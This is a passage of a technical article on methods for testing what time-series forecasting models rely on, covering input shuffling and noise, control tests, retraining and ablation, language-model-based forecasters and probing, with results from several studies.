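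A better outcome measure compares the change in the forecast with the change that should have happened. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for nine pretrained forecasters, using pairs of histories that differed in one parameter. It scored each response against that of a reference forecaster that uses the law behind the series, where 1 means the responses match in the relevant direction. The median score was 0.46, and three models' forecasts moved the wrong way when the slope of a trend changed. A pattern can therefore influence a forecast without improving it, so influence alone does not show reliance.

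### Controls that narrow the explanations

A negative control is a test in which the true effect is known to be zero. For a model that reads several variables, the researcher can include an irrelevant one, such as a demand record from a distant city in another decade, and shuffle only that. If the error rises, the cause must be a side effect of shuffling, because the variable held no useful information. The irrelevant variable should have the same spread and the same sort of cycle as the real ones, so that shuffling makes it look equally unusual. However, a model trained with the variable may have learned to ignore it, including any unusual values or patterns that shuffling creates. Finding no rise in error is therefore more informative for a pretrained model that wasn't trained with the variable.

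A model can also easily pass a negative control by ignoring everything, so the test needs a positive control too, a case where the pattern is known to be present and useful. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters a covariate (a second series supplied alongside the target) that was an exact copy of the target but ran ahead of it, so the input already contained the values to be forecast. On a random walk, adding this covariate reduced Chronos-2's error relative to persistence only from 1.02 to 0.98.

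Shuffling that covariate would barely raise Chronos-2's error. A researcher could correctly conclude from this that the model hardly uses the covariate, but not that the covariate contains no information or that the test is too weak to detect reliance. The researcher can check the test by running it on a model that does use the planted pattern, such as a simple rule that copies the covariate.

The order-blind comparison model, which might be a network that receives the values sorted by size, is a third control. A full shuffle cannot change its forecast, so any rise in its error means there is a mistake in the procedure, such as misaligned targets. Noise can raise its error, and the rise shows how much damage the noise does just by changing the level and spread of the values. But this control cannot show how the tested model reacts to strange input, because the two models may react differently.

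### A matched design with invented numbers

The most direct control compares two corruptions that differ in only one side effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that reads a week of hourly demand uses the daily cycle. The researcher cuts the week into 56 three-hour blocks, keeps the last block in place, and reorders the rest in two ways. The free shuffle puts them in any order, while the matched shuffle moves a block only to the same time on another day. For example, Tuesday's 6 to 9 a.m. block may trade places with Friday's.

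Both shuffles keep the values, the last three hours and the order within each block. Both mix up the days and create joins where blocks meet. Only the free shuffle destroys the daily cycle. (The match isn't perfect, since the free shuffle also creates bigger jumps at the joins.)

| Input | Daily cycle | Order of the days | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | 0.40 |
| Matched shuffle | Kept | Lost | 0.46 |
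| Free shuffle | Lost | Lost | 0.70 |
| Shuffle within each day | Lost | Kept | 0.55 |

The free shuffle raised the error by 0.30 and the matched shuffle by 0.06. Subtracting the second from the first attributes 0.24 of the increase to the daily cycle.

That subtraction assumes additivity, meaning that the side effects cost the same whether or not the cycle is there:

e(0, 1) − e(0, 0) = e(1, 1) − e(1, 0)

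The last row of the table tests this assumption. Shuffling the blocks within each day destroys the cycle but leaves each day's average unchanged. If the effects were additive, losing both the cycle and the order of the days would give an MSE of about 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61, but the actual MSE is 0.70. Losing the order of the days raises the MSE by at most 0.06 when the cycle is intact and by 0.15 when it is gone. The model probably falls back on the recent trend when the cycle is missing.

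The daily cycle thus contributes about 0.15 for this model when the rest of the window is intact, and 0.24 when the order of the days is already lost. The first figure is closer to the effect the researcher wants to measure, although it includes some damage from the joins. A researcher who can't build an input like the one in the last row should report 0.24 and state the assumption.

Additivity also depends on the measure. Effects that add up in MSE generally do not add up in RMSE or in ratios, so the researcher should choose the measure before looking for an interaction.

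### Why a steady rise with noise does not identify the property

In medicine, an effect that grows with the dose is evidence of a cause. Similarly, a forecast error that grows steadily with noise is evidence that the noise raised it, since chance rarely produces such a regular curve. But the curve doesn't show which property of the input mattered. For example, persistence copies the latest value and the seasonal repeat copies the value from one cycle earlier, but their curves are identical because each copies a single past value. Testing more noise levels wouldn't separate them, because more noise damages the latest value and the cycle together.

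*Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) adds noise in measured steps to series from known dynamical systems. Because the equations and the noise variance σ² are known, the best possible forecast is also known, and the researcher can measure how far a model falls short of it. The noise goes into the whole series, including the targets, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of corrupting the input.

One result runs against the usual curve. On the Rössler system, a chaotic system of three equations, these are the errors of Chronos-Bolt, an older relative of Chronos-2, for forecasts of 192 steps:

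| Noise (σ) | MSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107.7 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 44.3 | 2.10 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 2.58 |

Wang attributes the fall in MSE to context parroting, in which a model finds a stretch of its window that resembles the latest values and copies what came next. In this explanation, noise blurs the target and happens to bring it closer to the copy. But independent noise in the target can only raise the expected squared error, so the forecasts must also have changed for the error to fall.

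The CRPS, which depends much less on a few enormous errors than the MSE does, was higher at σ = 1.0 than without noise. The model may therefore have made some wildly inaccurate forecasts on the clean series that the noise happened to prevent. The lower MSE may also be due to chance, because the Chronos results come from one trajectory and one draw of the noise. Either way, knowing the system gives us reason to doubt that noise helps the model, which the MSE alone would suggest.

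Wang also shows how a diagnostic can improve for the wrong reason. If Fern, Wang's own model, captures a system correctly, what remains after its forecast should be Gaussian noise. On a system that switches between two stable states, Fern passed 66% of the checks for a Gaussian shape when the added noise was σ = 0.25 and 94% when it was σ = 2. Over the same range, the share of true values inside its 50% prediction intervals fell from 52% to 14%. The added noise was large enough to make the remainder look Gaussian whatever Fern had learned.

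### Explaining one model's advantage over another

If a property of the input explains why one model beats another, the gap between them should close when that property is removed from both models' inputs. Showing that the better model uses the property isn't enough, because the worse model may use it just as much.

The exchange-rate results of Zeng and colleagues allow a rough version of this check. At a 96-day horizon, shuffling the input values narrowed the gap between FEDformer's MSE and Linear's from 0.081 to about 0.026, removing about two-thirds of Linear's advantage. The rest must come from something other than the order of the values, such as a better estimate of the level.

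Models with similar accuracy can rely on different information. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast the flow of the Delaware River with and without readings from a second gauge 100 miles away. Changes in flow show up at the two gauges about 14 hours apart. With the second gauge, DLinear and Chronos-2 had almost the same scaled error, 6.69 and 6.74. Without it, the error rose to 8.82 for DLinear and 7.16 for Chronos-2. Much of DLinear's accuracy came from the second gauge, while most of Chronos-2's came from the target's own history.

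Tasks with known answers make such comparisons cleaner. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, built minimal tasks in which covariates determine the target. TabPFN-TS adapts a model pretrained on synthetic tables to time series. Both models received the covariates for the future as well as the past, so an error of zero was possible. In the identity task, the covariate is the target itself. In the aggregate task, a fixed formula combines traffic, electricity and solar data. These are the normalised MSEs with 1,344 hours of history and a horizon of 336:

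| Task | Chronos-2, no covariates | Chronos-2, with covariates | TabPFN-TS, no covariates | TabPFN-TS, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, electricity | 0.2037 | 0.0085 | 0.2367 | 0.0056 |
| Identity, solar | 0.1503 | 0.0456 | 0.2421 | 0.0000 |
| Aggregate | 0.1880 | 0.1940 | 0.2375 | 0.0008 |

Chronos-2 can copy a covariate fairly well but gained nothing from the three covariates in the aggregate task, even though TabPFN-TS's near-perfect score shows that they contained the information needed to predict the target. Chronos-2 is the better forecaster when neither model has covariates, so its advantage there must come from how it uses the target's past.

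Berthelier and colleagues tested that idea further with synthetic tasks in which the target depended on two covariates plus φ times its own previous value. They gave TabPFN-TS only the covariates and no information about time, so it served as an order-blind comparison model. With 168 steps of history and a horizon of 24, raising φ from 0 to 0.2 increased TabPFN-TS's error from 0.009 to 0.044, while Chronos-2's error barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.199. As φ rose further, Chronos-2 increasingly outperformed TabPFN-TS. Because the researchers changed only φ, this is good evidence that dependence on past values explains the shift in ranking. Neither model is better in general, since the ranking depends on how strongly the target depends on its own past.

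### From the model to the world

A model can rely heavily on a pattern that does not cause the outcome it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article uses the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. Corrupting the barometer readings would make a storm-forecasting model less accurate, but moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. A series' past values can also predict its later values without causing them. Electricity demand at 6 p.m. yesterday predicts demand at 6 p.m. today because people keep similar hours. If a power cut had reduced yesterday's demand to zero, today's would still be close to normal.

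*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested whether forecasting models can distinguish an association from the effect of an intervention. In Bai's synthetic data, a hidden variable drives both a control X, such as a price, and an outcome Y. In one experiment, X had no effect on Y. Bai gave each model a history and compared its forecasts for two future paths of X. Chronos-2 predicted that Y would change by 0.47 per unit of X, and three other models predicted changes of 0.44 to 0.72. When the histories came from data in which X varied at random, independently of the hidden variable, the same models correctly predicted no change.

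X was useful for forecasting because it carried information about the hidden variable. A corruption test would correctly show that the models relied on it, but that reliance is not evidence that changing the price would change the outcome. *Causal-INSIGHT* (2026) makes the same distinction. It fixes one input of a trained model at a chosen value and traces the response. The resulting graphs describe which variables influence the model's predictions, not the causal structure that produced the data.

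To support a causal claim about the world, a researcher needs an experiment on the real system or observational data that can substitute for one. Scheines argues that such data sometimes exist. For example, a variable that affects X, and can affect Y only through X, can serve in place of random assignment. Measuring the common cause of X and Y and adjusting for it can also work.

Even then, the model's response may be a poor estimate of the real effect. Bai built pairs of systems in which X and Y had the same averages, variances and correlation but X's true effect on Y differed. Without data on the common cause, no method could tell the two systems apart, so giving the same answer for both was correct. When Bai supplied that data, including future values, ordinary regression recovered the full difference in effect. Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it, and another forecaster, TiRex-2, recovered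 34%.

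## Comparing the test with retraining and ablation

Corrupting the input at test time shows whether a particular trained model uses temporal order. Researchers also retrain models on corrupted data and ablate parts of them, and these experiments answer different questions:

| Question | Experiment | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does this trained model use order? | Corrupt the input at test time | The test input |
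| Does order help a model that can adapt to losing it? | Train a new model on corrupted data, then test it on data corrupted in the same way | The training data, the weights and the test input |
| Does this part of the model matter? | Remove or replace the part | The model |

Corrupting the input, retraining and ablation can give different results even for the same forecasting model. Suppose shuffling the order of past inputs doubles the error of a model that forecasts electricity demand. A new model trained on shuffled windows might do nearly as well as the original by making more use of the weather forecast. Removing the original model's attention layer might have no effect if a linear layer tracks the order.

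### Retraining on corrupted data

Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the remove-and-retrain method in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to compare attribution methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average colour in both the training and the test images, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. The further accuracy fell, the better the attribution method had picked out the informative pixels. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

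A researcher can test temporal order in the same way by shuffling both the training and test windows. The model is then trained on shuffled input, which removes the distribution shift that complicates the ordinary test.

The earlier seasonal series shows how much difference this can make. On clean windows, the best forecast that multiplies the value one cycle earlier by a single weight w uses w = 0.8 and has an MSE of 0.36. After a full shuffle of a long window, the value in that position no longer helps predict the target, and a forecast with weight w has an MSE of 1 + w².

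| Model | Weight | MSE on shuffled windows | Rise from 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean windows | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Retrained on shuffled windows | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Half of the original model's rise in error comes from the loss of information, and the other half comes from the model still relying on a value that has become useless. If training always finds the best weights, retraining can't raise error more than the test-time shuffle does, because training could always return the old weights. Real training sometimes gets stuck or overfits, so there can be exceptions.

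The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model. Suppose two sensors record the same temperature and a forecaster uses only the first. Corrupting the first sensor's history at test time raises the forecaster's error, but a retrained model can use the second sensor instead and do as well as before. The retraining result correctly shows that the first sensor is dispensable, but it doesn't show whether the original forecaster relied on it.

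Retraining measures how much a kind of information helps a type of model, given the other inputs. It can't be used to check a model already in service, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without its training data.

### One shuffled order or many

The result of retraining also depends on whether every example gets the same new order. Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment*. They trained networks to identify what a person was hearing from seven consecutive brain scans, taken about two seconds apart. The score is how often the right stretch of speech is among a network's top ten choices out of about 2,000, and guessing gives 0.5%.

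Their main model, NOEMA, uses convolutions, which are small filters that combine neighbouring scans. The comparison model, Context MLP, joins the seven scans into one long list and has separate weights for each position. Caris and colleagues trained both from scratch under each rule, using data from three participants:

| Order of the scans | NOEMA | Context MLP |
|---|---|---|
| True order | 42.7% | 33.7% |
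| One shuffled order shared by all examples | 4.3 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| A separate shuffled order for each example | 18.5 points lower | 10.9 points lower |

A shared reordering destroys no information, because it can be undone. Context MLP can adapt to it by learning the same weights in the new order. NOEMA's filters assume that neighboring scans in the input are also neighbors in time, so its loss of 4.3 points shows how well its design suits the true order. Applying the same reordering only at test time would probably have hurt Context MLP badly, because its weights would no longer match the positions.

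When the scans are put in a separate order for each example, neither network has information about when each scan was taken. NOEMA's score falls to about 24% and Context MLP's to about 23%. Versions trained on the central scan alone scored 28.7% and 25.4%, so including six more scans in an unknown order was worse than leaving them out.

A likely reason is that the speech to be identified is matched in time to the central scan, and shuffling removes the information about which scan that is. Some of the drop may come from this loss, much as shuffling a forecasting window hides which value is last. Shuffling only the other six scans would separate this effect from reliance on patterns across scans.

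### Retraining on satellite images

Estopinan, Servajean and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Species Distribution Modeling From Sentinel-2 Image Time-Series*, used retraining to test whether seasonal patterns help predict where orchids grow. Their network receives twelve satellite images of a place, one for each month, and predicts which species someone recorded there. The dataset has almost a million records of about 14,000 species. The researchers trained four versions of the network and tested each on the kind of input it was trained on. The score is the chance that the right species is among the top 30 predictions, averaged over species.

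| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Twelve months in order | 0.286 |
| Twelve months, shuffled separately for each record | 0.216 |
| The average of the twelve images, repeated twelve times | 0.215 |
| One random month, repeated twelve times | 0.149 |

Shuffling the months lowered the network's score by about a quarter, leaving it no better than a network given only the yearly average. Estopinan and colleagues conclude that the order of the months carries important information, such as the seasonal cycle.

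The experiment shows that the calendar position of each image matters, which is a weaker claim than that the network uses how the landscape changes from month to month. The network may rely only on which image is from July. Its first layer has separate weights for each month, so, like Context MLP, it could probably adapt with almost no loss of performance if the months were reordered the same way in every example.

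Cloud may also explain part of the gap between the yearly average and the single month. A randomly chosen month may show mostly cloud, while the average always includes some clearer views. Training a version on each place's clearest month would show how much of the gap comes from visibility.

These experiments take much more computation than a test-time shuffle. Each version took about 100 hours to train on several graphics processors, whereas a shuffle would only have required running the trained network again on about 50,000 test records. Because training involves chance, a careful comparison also requires training each version several times.

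### Ways to ablate a component

Ablation leaves the input intact and changes the model. There are several ways to do it:

- Remove the module and connect the parts on either side. This usually requires retraining, because the later parts have never received such input.
- Randomise the module's weights, which keeps its structure but erases what it has learned. The researcher can freeze the random weights or train them along with the rest of the model.
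- Keep all the weights and replace the module's activations, which are the numbers it passes on. The replacements can be zeros, the average activations over many inputs, or the activations from another input.

The choice of replacement can change the result enormously. Suppose a forecast is the sum of a component's output and some other terms. The output has mean m and variance v, all its variation is useful, and the model's clean MSE is E₀. The replacements then have these effects:

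| Replacement | Expected MSE | If E₀ = 0.5, m = 5 and v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | E₀ + v + m² | 26.5 |
| The average | E₀ + v | 1.5 |
| The value from another input | E₀ + 2v | 2.5 |

Suppose a component's output varies only slightly around 5. Replacing it with zero makes the component look vital, but nearly all of the damage comes from removing the constant 5, which carries no information about the input. Replacing it with its average removes only the variation. In a nonlinear network, however, the average may be a value that the component never produces. If a component outputs 1 by day and −1 by night, its average is near 0, and later layers may respond to that unpredictably. Replacing the output with one from another input always gives a realistic value, but that value can conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the true input.

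Ablation alone doesn't show whether a component handles order, since the component might matter because it tracks the level. To find out, a researcher can run the model on a shuffled copy of the same window, store the component's activations, and substitute them for the component's usual activations while the model runs on the intact window. If the error rises almost as much as it does when the whole input is shuffled, most of the information about order probably reaches the forecast through that component.

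### How other parts compensate

A small effect from an ablation doesn't mean that the component was idle, because another part may do the same job. Take the seasonal series again, where a model that knows the cycle exactly has an MSE of 0.2. Suppose two components, A and B, both compute the cycle, and the forecast is the average of their outputs. These are the effects of replacing an output by its average:

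| Ablation | MSE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.0 |
| A only, then retraining the rest | 0.2 |

The cycle has a variance of 0.8. Ablating either component halves the predicted cycle, which adds a quarter of that variance, or 0.2, to the error. Ablating both adds 0.8, twice the 0.4 that the two single ablations add in total. If the researcher retrains the model after ablating A, the model can take the whole cycle from B, so A seems to contribute nothing.

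Compensation can also happen without retraining. Many networks contain layers that rescale their input to a standard size, and such a layer would enlarge the halved cycle again. The best safeguard is to ablate components both individually and together, just as a researcher should corrupt related inputs together.

Large models probably have a lot of this duplication. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of substantial redundancy inside large time-series models.

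### Removing the language model from a forecaster

Compensation matters in a dispute over whether language models help with forecasting. Several forecasting models pass a time series through a language model already trained on text, in the hope that its skill with sequences of words will carry over to numbers. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* tested three of these models with both ablation and shuffling. Time-LLM uses LLaMA with frozen weights, while OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2 and train only a small part of it.

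The researchers removed the language model from each forecaster, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single Transformer block, each with random starting weights. They then trained the remaining parts and any replacement together. Using 13 datasets and two error measures, MAE and MSE, gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster. The middle column gives the study's headline result, and the last column is a count from its published averages, excluding ties.

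| Forecaster | Comparisons in which at least one ablation was better | Comparisons in which plain removal was better |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

The headline counts record a win for the ablations whenever any of the three beats the original forecaster. If all four versions were equally good and luck alone decided the ranking, an ablation would come first in three-quarters of the comparisons, or 19.5 of 26. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference. Luck is unlikely to explain 26 out of 26 for Time-LLM, so at least one of the simple replacements probably improves on its language model.

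Even if a method performs equally well with and without its language model, that counts against the language model, because including it takes so much more computation. On weather data, Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train. Without the language model, it has about 200,000 parameters and took two minutes.

The study also compared four versions of CALF, with pretrained or random weights in GPT-2, and with or without fine-tuning. Across eight datasets and two error measures, the fine-tuned version with random starting weights was best eight times, and the original was best three times. The version with random weights and no fine-tuning was never the best, but its MSE was at most 4% above the original's on every dataset. The rest of CALF can evidently produce good forecasts even with an untrained language model.

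These results describe what a forecaster can do after retraining. They don't establish that the original forecasters didn't use the language model, since the remaining parts may have learned to compensate for its removal.

#### The shuffle test on the same forecasters

The study corrupted the input of every version to see whether the language models help capture the order of the data. The table gives the percentage rise in error when forecasting 96 hours ahead on ETTh1 and 24 weeks ahead on Illness, a dataset of weekly flu figures. "Half" means only the first half of the window was shuffled, and "swap" means its two halves changed places.

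| Version | Full, ETTh1 | Full, Illness | Half, ETTh1 | Half, Illness | Swap, ETTh1 | Swap, Illness | Masked, ETTh1 | Masked, Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 51.8 | 99.0 | 5.6 | 33.6 | 79.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 64.6 |
| No language model | 56.0 | 76.5 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 89.7 | 18.4 | 39.5 | 53.0 |
| Attention layer | 53.8 | 72.7 | 3.3 | 20.4 | 92.2 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 44.6 |
| Transformer block | 50.3 | 74.5 | 3.4 | 23.0 | 89.2 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 49.3 |
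| OneFitsAll | 62.1 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 30.9 | 16.6 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 77.5 |
| No language model | 58.6 | 68.9 | 6.1 | 13.0 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 36.1 | 43.5 |
| Attention layer | 68.5 | 108.3 | 9.0 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 44.2 | 34.4 | 74.2 |
| Transformer block | 58.0 | 90.8 | 7.8 | 27.4 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 30.2 | 60.6 |
| CALF | 50.5 | 113.0 | 9.6 | 47.4 | 5.6 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 22.9 |
| No language model | 56.2 | 118.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 6.1 | 45.8 | 10.4 | 28.9 |
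| Attention layer | 51.9 | 87.3 | 10.8 | 42.4 | 5.8 | 35.1 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Transformer block | 50.3 | 102.6 | 8.5 | 56.2 | 5.5 | 32.6 | 7.0 | 26.0 |

The ETTh1 results support the study's conclusion that the language models made the forecasters no more vulnerable to shuffling. The full shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% with the language model and 56.0% without it, and the gaps for the other two forecasters were similarly small.

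The introduction to the same paper misleadingly describes the result as "no appreciable change in performance" under shuffling. A full shuffle raised the error of every version by at least 50%, but on ETTh1 the size of the increase was nearly the same across versions.

The Illness results fit the conclusion less well. Time-LLM's error rose by 99.0% under the full shuffle, compared with 76.5% without the language model, and it rose more than that of all three ablations under every corruption. Time-LLM had the lowest clean error of the four models at this horizon, which makes any given rise a larger percentage. But multiplying the percentages by the clean errors shows that its absolute error also rose the most, whether the percentages refer to MAE or MSE. On this dataset, the version with the language model was both more accurate 24 weeks ahead and more dependent on order.

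That is weak evidence. Illness has only 966 weekly values, and about a fifth of them are for testing. Time-LLM and the version without the language model have overlapping 95% intervals for clean MSE. At horizons of 48 and 60 weeks, Time-LLM had a higher MSE than any of its ablations. OneFitsAll doesn't show the same pattern, since replacing its language model with an attention layer made it more sensitive to the full shuffle.

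Even identical rises in error wouldn't show that the language model plays no part in handling order. The language model might track order in the original forecasters, while in the retrained ablations the final linear layer, which can have separate weights for each position, might do so instead. To settle this, a researcher would have to take the trained forecaster and, without retraining it, replace the language model's activations with those from a shuffled window.

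#### A reply with much more data

Qiu and colleagues argue that these negative results come from small datasets and from training on one dataset at a time. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together, part of a collection with over 8 billion observations. They then tested the forecasters on held-out parts of ten of these datasets and on seven unseen datasets. In one design, the language model stays frozen and the forecaster learns to translate the series into something like word representations. In the other, the language model trains along with the rest of the forecaster.

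They compared pretrained weights, random weights and no language model. The table counts wins by MSE over all 17 test datasets, based on their published results:

| Comparison | Frozen language model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained beats none | 12 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Pretrained beats random weights | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Random weights beat none | 2 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

When the language model is frozen, how much pretraining appears to help depends heavily on the choice of ablation. The pretrained model beats one with randomised weights on every dataset, but that baseline is easy to beat because a frozen random network scrambles its input and usually does worse than having no language model. By MAE, the random network did worse than no language model on all 17 datasets. The pretrained model does better than no language model on 12 of the 17, which is a much weaker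 result.

When the language model can train, one with random weights usually does better than no language model, so some of the benefit must come from having a large trainable network in the middle, regardless of what it learned from text. Comparing pretrained with random weights in this design isolates the effect of pretraining, and pretrained weights do better in 12 of 17 comparisons.

The advantage of pretrained GPT-2 is greatest on unseen data. With the frozen design, keeping it gave better results than removing it on six of the seven unseen datasets, but on only six of the ten familiar ones. On the unseen NASDAQ dataset, the MSE was 0.735 with the pretrained model and 1.854 without it. On ETTh1 and ETTm1, removing the model worked better, as it did for Time-LLM in the earlier study, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

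Removing the language model can also remove useful information. Qiu and colleagues give the language model a written description of each dataset and some statistics about the window, and leaving these out made forecasts noticeably worse, especially on unseen datasets. A version with no language model presumably can't read the description, so part of its disadvantage may come from the missing text rather than from weakness with temporal patterns.

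Qiu and colleagues also trained a router that sends each piece of a series either through the language model or around it. With the frozen pretrained model, the router sent 65% to 84% of the pieces from unseen datasets through the model, compared with 14% to 26% when the model had random weights. They see this as direct evidence that the language model is useful where it is used. But on ZafNoo, an unseen dataset, 78% of the pieces went through the pretrained model, even though removing it reduced the MSE from 0.547 to 0.512. A router can therefore send most pieces through a language model that doesn't reduce the error.

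#### Starting from language or from scratch

Other researchers have tested pretraining by changing only the starting weights and then training the whole model on time series. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) did this with the language model T5, using three sizes and three ways of encoding the numbers. The pretrained versions ended with lower error in every case. The randomly initialised versions levelled off while the pretrained ones were still improving, so more training didn't close the gap.

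This contradicts the CALF result, where random starting weights did best most often. One difference is that Riachi and colleagues trained T5 on a large and varied collection of series, whereas CALF is trained on one dataset at a time and has other parts that can compensate.

The gap may also partly reflect how easily the models train. Among randomly initialised versions of T5, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, which suggests that training failed to make good use of their size. Better training settings might then narrow the gap. Riachi and colleagues also raise the possibility that pretraining helps simply because the model has seen more data.

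Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, found a similar advantage with a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. The randomly initialised version needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to reach a given level of performance. They also measured whether different series pushed the weights in the same direction during training. The series did so from the first step in the pretrained model, but only after 64 to 256 steps in the random one, when its error also began to fall. These results suggest that pretraining gives the model a head start in learning, which is compatible with a small network doing just as well on a single dataset.

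Neither study removes the language model, so neither can show that a forecaster needs a network that large. They also don't shuffle the input, so the better forecasts could come from better use of temporal order or from something else, such as a better estimate of the series' level.

In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasters. They point out that removing the language model may do no harm either because the benchmarks contain no useful text or because the way of encoding the numbers isn't what limits accuracy. Distinguishing these explanations would take an experiment that varies both the encoding and the presence of the language model, on tasks where the text matters. The components for this experiment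 exist, but according to Xu and colleagues, nobody has yet reported running it.

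## Comparing the test with probing

Unlike corrupting the input, probing shows some of what happens inside a model. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the time of day, from the activations of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. A good score means that the activations contain the property in a form the probe can use, but the larger model's forecast may not depend on it.

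### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that forecasts hourly electricity demand keeps track of the daily cycle. Training a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the forecaster on many windows and save the activations of one layer. Each window gives a list of d numbers, h.
2. Label each window with the hour, t, of its last value. Since 11 p.m. and midnight are neighbours, the label should be the pair sin(2πt/24) and cos(2πt/24), not the hour itself.
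3. Choose the weights W and b that bring Wh + b as close as possible to the labels.
4. Score the probe on series it hasn't seen, usually with R², the share of the labels' variance that it explains.

Using new series in the last step prevents a misleadingly high score. With 128 activations and 500 windows, a linear probe would explain about 26% of the variance of a random label on the windows it was trained on.

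The probe's label for a trend could be the slope of the window, and its label for time order could be whether the window is intact or shuffled. A step's position in the window is a poor label for time order, because a probe could read it from a Transformer's positional encoding even if the researcher had shuffled the values.

Synthetic series are easy to label because the researcher knows the parameters that generated them. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) generated seven kinds of series and trained linear probes on each layer of two pretrained models, Chronos and MOMENT. The probes predicted autoregressive coefficients, trend slopes and sudden changes of level fairly well, mostly by the second layer. They did worse on frequencies and on cycles whose speed varied. The scores are mean squared errors, which depend on each parameter's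 range, so they are more reliable for comparing layers than for comparing properties.

The choice of examples also affects what a probe learns. To test for periodicity, *EIDOS* measures how well each layer separates sine waves from white noise, using 1,000 pairs. But a sine wave is also much smoother than white noise, so activations that reflect only smoothness could separate the two. Comparing sine waves with smooth series that have no cycle would be a stricter test.

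### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

If a researcher can calculate a property from the window, a flexible probe might also calculate it from activations that merely pass on the input. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this problem in language models. In a control task, the probe has to learn an arbitrary label for each word. If it learns these labels about as well as the real property, its score on the real property is weak evidence about the larger model.

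A raw-input baseline addresses the problem more directly. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, examined Toto, a pretrained model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. They trained linear probes on its activations to read four labels, and compared them with models that received the original window. They also probed a copy of Toto with random weights, and trained probes on shuffled labels to find the score expected by chance. The scores are F1 averaged over classes and over five splits of the data:

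| Label | Toto | Best raw-input model | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or medium gap between readings | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Domain, such as databases | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

Toto's activations predict a series' domain clearly better than those of a copy with random weights, but a decision-tree model given 15 summary features of the window does as well as Toto. Only two properties, the time between readings and the type of measurement, are easier to predict from Toto's activations than from the input. Even for these two, the input may contain just as much information, because the raw-input models learned from only 500 series, while Toto had already trained on a large collection.

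#### Correlated variables and chance

A probe can also appear to detect one property when it is using another that is correlated with it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a Transformer on artificial sentences of 32 symbols. A hidden variable generates each pair of neighbouring symbols, a deeper variable generates each pair of hidden variables, and so on. Where the activations encoded a pair's symbols, the correlation alone let a probe recover 11% to 23% of the variance of the hidden variable that generated them.

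To separate the variables, Cagnetta and Acevedo reversed the regression. They predicted the activations from all 63 variables at once, so a variable gets a share of the activations' variance only if it explains some that the other variables don't.

This method needs a control too, because even an irrelevant variable explains some variance by chance. If it has v possible values and the researcher uses P independent examples, its expected share of the unexplained variance is:

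(v − 1)/P

With 32 values and 262,144 sentences, the share expected by chance is about 0.01%. Quadrupling the number of sentences cuts a chance share to a quarter but leaves a real one unchanged. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore repeated the analysis with a quarter of the sentences and accepted a share only if it changed by less than a factor of two.

The same check is useful for forecasters, where samples are usually much smaller. With 500 independent windows, an hour-of-day label with 24 values would explain 4.6% of the unexplained variance by chance, and more if the windows overlap.

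Cagnetta and Acevedo also explain why untrained networks can get good probe scores. Their sentences begin with one of only 256 possible pairs of symbols, but each position has 768 activations. If a network responds differently to each pair, even at random, a probe can therefore read any property of the pair from the activations. Probing a network with random weights as a baseline reveals this problem.

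### Information that the forecast doesn't use

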